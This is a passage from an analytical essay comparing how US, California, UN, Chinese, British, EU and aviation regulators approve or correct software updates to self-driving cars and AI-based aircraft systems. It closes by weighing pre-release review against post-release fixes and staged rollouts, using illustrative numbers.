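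A broad permit weakens even that check. Waymo told the state's utilities regulator in January 2026 that its permit covered all road types, speed limits and hours, and all weather except widespread snow or ice. Apart from the permitted area, these terms had not changed since March 2025, eight months before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. Waymo therefore decided when passengers could ride on freeways through its own staged rollout, without a new decision by the department.

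California also requires manufacturers to certify that they will update their systems when safety or a change in traffic law makes this necessary. A manufacturer that sells driverless cars to the public must keep them from driving themselves until they have installed any such validated updates. This is a reasonable way to keep cars from running old, faulty software, but it also spreads any regression in a required update to every car.

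The department relies on enforcement after release for most software problems. A manufacturer must send it a copy of any federal defect report the day the report is filed. The department can limit the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in the car. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did when it took Waymo off the state's freeways. It can also immediately suspend a permit if a manufacturer deploys functions it did not disclose, or suspend vehicles with an open federal recall of their driving system. To have a restriction lifted, the manufacturer must submit data on how it dealt with the problem.

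Robotaxi companies also need permission from the utilities regulator. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the 2026 rules left that regulator's requirements unchanged. After the motor vehicle department approved new areas and a new vehicle for Waymo in November 2025, Waymo had to ask the utilities regulator to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as helping riders after an interrupted trip. In the previous round, the utilities regulator gave its approval about six weeks after the motor vehicle department did. Neither approval involved a review of each software release.

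### United Nations rules on updates

Many countries outside the United States use type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UN Regulation 156, which took effect in 2021, extends this system to software updates. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. For each update, it has to assess and record whether the change affects any approved system. If it does, the manufacturer needs the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one; otherwise, it can send the update without asking the authority. Inspectors can use an identification number for the approved software to check what a car is running.

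The regulation also requires that a car be able to return to its earlier software, or reach a safe state, if an installation fails, for example because the update stops halfway. This requirement wouldn't have helped with Waymo's August release, which installed correctly but made the cars drive worse.

The manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update matters, which is hard with a retrained model. An update can make a model fail many scenes it used to pass while its average score barely changes, as happened with PlanTF in *ContinualDrive*, so a manufacturer that looked only at the average would record almost no effect. The same difficulty arises with the UN vehicle forum's guidance, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It states that AI updates should not "significantly modify" certified functions without renewed certification,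 so someone has to decide what is significant.

These rules leave little room for full online learning, because a model that changes while driving never has a finished version to approve. By early 2021, regulators had heard that learning on individual vehicles was an unresolved issue, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At a meeting described in UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA agreed that new versions of approval-relevant AI software need approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union added that such software would have to be frozen and tested first. This position rests mostly on caution, because there is no field record showing that road vehicles that learn while driving are more dangerous, and no accepted way to show that they are safe. Laboratory evidence gives some support for caution, since EvoPSF's collision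 rate almost tripled when it trained on unfiltered labels.

### The new global rules on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving. Global Technical Regulation 26 is meant for all the main markets, including the United States and China, but each country decides whether and how to put it into law. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't do so. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval.

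Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of that period, in late January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's July report, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), gave an earlier expected date, about a month after the report.

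Under the new rules, a manufacturer must run a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits. It must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles in service. The rules require at least the standard of a competent human driver but set no numerical limits. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on these processes than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

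There are good reasons to avoid a fixed test, since manufacturers could train for it and a threshold chosen today might suit neither a motorway truck nor a city robotaxi. But without thresholds, two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same safety case. Under the agreement behind Regulation 185, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals, so the most lenient authority's approvals could affect roads in other countries. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules the start of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

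The rules for updates are among the unfinished parts. "System updates and thresholds" is on a list of future work that GlobalAutoRegs summarised in May 2026. In October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" under which authorities would check how a company handles its data, models, tests and changes. A company with an approved process could then update its models without a new approval each time, which would let it repair faults quickly. But a good process doesn't prevent every faulty release. Waymo had a detailed release process in 2025 and still sent out the school-bus fault.

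In the same month, Japan said it wants regulators to consider special requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single model handles everything from camera images to driving decisions, because investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission suggested that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. One example of such a failure is the groups of Waymo cars that entered the same closed lanes.

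### Monitoring cars in service

The UN rules require manufacturers to investigate and report safety-relevant events, and to use the findings to revise their hazard analysis. The evidence supports this duty more strongly than most pre-release checks, because only driving on real roads can show how often very rare events happen. It is also the least developed part of the system. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the safety assessment of automated vehicles already in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

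Crashes are too rare to be a useful test of most releases, so the Commission has looked for measures that give earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American collection of recordings of people driving their own cars. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, compared with 0.832 for time to collision. The score is the chance that the measure ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

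That result is useful, but a score of 0.883 still allows many false alarms. Suppose a limit on following distance flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, which would be consistent with that score. Among 100,000 normal stretches and one crash, it would flag about 20,000 of the normal stretches. The measure would therefore work better for comparing two releases than for identifying individual dangerous moments. The study also covers human drivers. A robotaxi may keep a generous following distance and still illegally pass a school bus, so a regulator would need other measures for other kinds of failure.

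A separate UN rule, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers driver assistance systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. It took effect in September 2024 and has sections on monitoring how the system operates and on identifying its software.

### China

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened control of updates with a notice on internet-connected cars. Manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the industry ministry before sending them out. Updates also need approval if they change a car's main technical parameters or add automated driving at Level 3 or above, where the driver can stop watching the road. Manufacturers can't use updates to conceal defects, and they must treat any update that repairs a defect as a recall.

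On 29 March, three people died when a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province shortly after its driver-assistance system had been steering. The ministry met carmakers on 16 April and, in its published summary, told them to test driver assistance thoroughly and not to exaggerate what it can do. Press accounts of the meeting added that companies could no longer test unfinished driver assistance on customers through public betas and should send out fewer updates.

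A public beta can find faults that internal testers miss, as Tesla's version 10.3 beta did within hours. But the people in nearby cars haven't agreed to take part, and a company can find common faults with far fewer vehicles. These two objections support ending public betas without relying on the Xiaomi crash, which prompted the meeting but doesn't show that beta testing causes crashes.

The demand for fewer updates has a weaker basis. A company that releases less often has more time to test, but it also puts more changes into each release, so engineers have more possible causes to search through when a fault appears. Known faults may also go unfixed for longer.

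China is also adding a mandatory standard for automated driving at Levels 3 and 4. GlobalAutoRegs gives its publication date as 30 July 2026. The standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative at the UN forum said the national rules build on the draft global regulation with more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

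### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must authorise a vehicle before it can legally count as self-driving, and the government monitors it afterwards. The vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person watching it. A named company then has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to that standard, including after updates.

The government must set safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is stricter than the comparison with average drivers that Waymo and IIHS use, and it is a judgement about what the public should have to accept. Crash statistics can't directly show whether a company has met it because, as Waymo points out, nobody can calculate the crash rate of careful and competent drivers.

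The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish reports. The government can demand information, fine a company, order it to fix a problem, and change or suspend an authorisation. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime, for the company and in some cases for its managers. Special inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. The government planned to start the full system in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how regulators handle updates under it.

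### The EU's AI Act

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act deals most explicitly with systems that keep learning after sale. A high-risk AI system must pass an assessment before it goes on the market, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. But a change to the system or its performance doesn't count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and the first assessment covered it. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become training data and make the system worse, which is the feedback problem in EvoPSF.

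The rule for planned changes works well for self-adjustment within set limits. A provider could describe a value such as openpilot's steering lag, give its permitted range and test both ends. With a retrained driving model, the provider can describe the training process and the acceptance test in advance, but not every resulting change in behaviour. An assessor would have almost nothing to check in a plan that contained only the statement "the model will improve with new data".

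The Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to most vehicles, because it leaves road vehicles, trains and aircraft to the EU's existing safety laws for each. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the transport laws. The Act does classify an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. A learned traffic-signal controller could qualify if its failure would endanger people. It is less clear whether a controller would qualify if it only divides up the green time while fixed logic prevents conflicting green lights.

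The Act also lets providers test systems for the high-risk uses it names, including road traffic, in real conditions before the assessment. The provider needs an approved plan and can test for six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must give informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These conditions are easier to meet for a hiring tool than for a junction, where thousands of drivers would have to consent each day and a green light can't be reversed after a crash.

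None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies need were not ready.

The EU has had a separate type-approval regulation for driverless cars since 2022. Because the European Commission considers performance tests alone insufficient for such complex systems, manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risks during its lifetime. The regulation originally limited approvals to small series, which for cars means 1,500 of a type per year. A 2026 amendment prepares for unlimited numbers of cars that park themselves, and the Commission cites their very low speed in car parks. The cap is cautious but sensible, because it limits how many cars can share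 a fault even if the failure rate was predicted incorrectly.

### Aircraft

US and European aviation regulators plan for models that stay fixed after approval. The FAA still treats AI that learns in operation as a research topic. EASA separates offline learning, which ends before approval, from online learning, which continues in operation. Its March 2024 guidance covers only models frozen at approval, and only at two levels of automation, where the AI either assists people or works with them under human oversight. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover the same two levels. Neither agency has a standard way to approve a safety-critical model that keeps learning in flight.

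Developers can still retrain a frozen model, but the new version counts as a change to the aircraft's design. Existing aviation rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operation or airworthiness, and otherwise as major. In Europe, major changes usually go to the agency, but an approved design organisation can approve many minor ones itself, so regulators don't have to review every small correction. For the retraining of a neural network to count as minor, the developer would first have to show that it had no appreciable effect. A small change in the parameters wouldn't prove this, since small changes can still have appreciable effects, as the adapters in *ContinualDrive* showed.

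Regulators prefer frozen models out of caution, supported by a few trials such as NASA's F-15 flights, in which a learning network contributed to an oscillation. Freezing also helps after an accident, because investigators can rerun the same version and try to reproduce the failure, which may no longer occur in a model that has kept learning. But a frozen model can't adapt to a jammed control surface, so freezing means losing a possible benefit that nobody has yet measured well.

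### Two standards for AI in vehicles

In December 2024, the standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. It gives regulators who ask for a safety case some idea of what a good one contains, by describing how to set safety requirements for a machine-learned component, manage its data, test it and monitor it after release. It adds to older car standards that cover hardware and software faults and systems that are unsafe even when nothing is broken.

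UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product. Developers must consider a long list of hazards, get an independent assessment of the safety case, and track indicators that could prove its assumptions wrong. If they change the software, they must work out which parts of the safety case are affected. In this respect, UL 4600 is stricter than California's permit rules, which don't require a revised safety case for every release.

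Neither standard sets an acceptable crash rate or a number of test miles. A company that follows one has shown that it worked through the right questions, but its answers can still be wrong. Neither is law in itself, though California requires safety cases to follow "relevant standards and best practices" without naming them in that requirement.

### Approval before an update or correction after it

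Regulators differ most in which changes need a new approval.

| System | What requires approval | What a company can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Nothing, if the car still meets equipment standards | Replace the driving software |
| California | A new area, road type, vehicle or other listed change | Release new software for the same service |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects an approved system | Send other updates after recording the assessment |
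| China | Changes to main parameters or Level 3 and above | Send other updates after filing them |
| EU AI Act, from late 2027 | A substantial change that the first assessment did not cover | Make changes that it did cover |
| Aviation | A major change to the design | In Europe, approve many minor changes in-house |

The best argument for requiring approval before release is that a later fix can't undo an injury. An outside reviewer also has no sales to lose by rejecting an update. But review only helps if it finds faults that the company missed. Waymo's August release had passed the company's own checks, and a regulator looking at the same results would probably have approved it. Review would be more useful if the regulator had its own private test scenes, including one of a school bus that takes a long time to load.

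Correcting faults after release draws on how cars behave on the road, and it lets companies make repairs quickly. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding to send it. A month-long review would have left the faulty software on the road for longer. However, someone has to notice a fault before the company can fix it.

Whether reviewing updates before release reduces injuries depends on how many injuries the review prevents by catching harmful updates and how many it allows by delaying good ones. Suppose a company sends out 20 updates and one is harmful, causing four injuries a week for the eight weeks before the company withdraws it. A review that catches half of such updates would prevent 16 injuries on average. If each of the 19 good updates prevents one injury every five weeks, and the review delays each by four weeks, the delays would allow about 15 injuries, nearly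 cancelling the benefit.

If the company would withdraw a bad update within a week, the review prevents only two injuries and does more harm than good. If the review takes one week instead of four, the delay causes about four injuries and the review is clearly worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and no regulator has published real ones. Only release records that operators keep private could show what share of updates are harmful, what share a review would catch and how long companies take to notice a bad one.

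Regulators could also limit how many cars receive a new version before there are results from the road. California can already restrict a fleet's size, and the EU's small-series cap limits the number of vehicles of a given type, but neither applies automatically to each new release. A rule that allowed an update on only 5% of cars for the first week would delay the benefits of a good update almost as much as a week-long review. But compared with an immediate release to every car, it would reduce the harm from a bad update during that week by about 95%, even if no reviewer could have found the fault. It would also give engineers some results from the road before the wider release.
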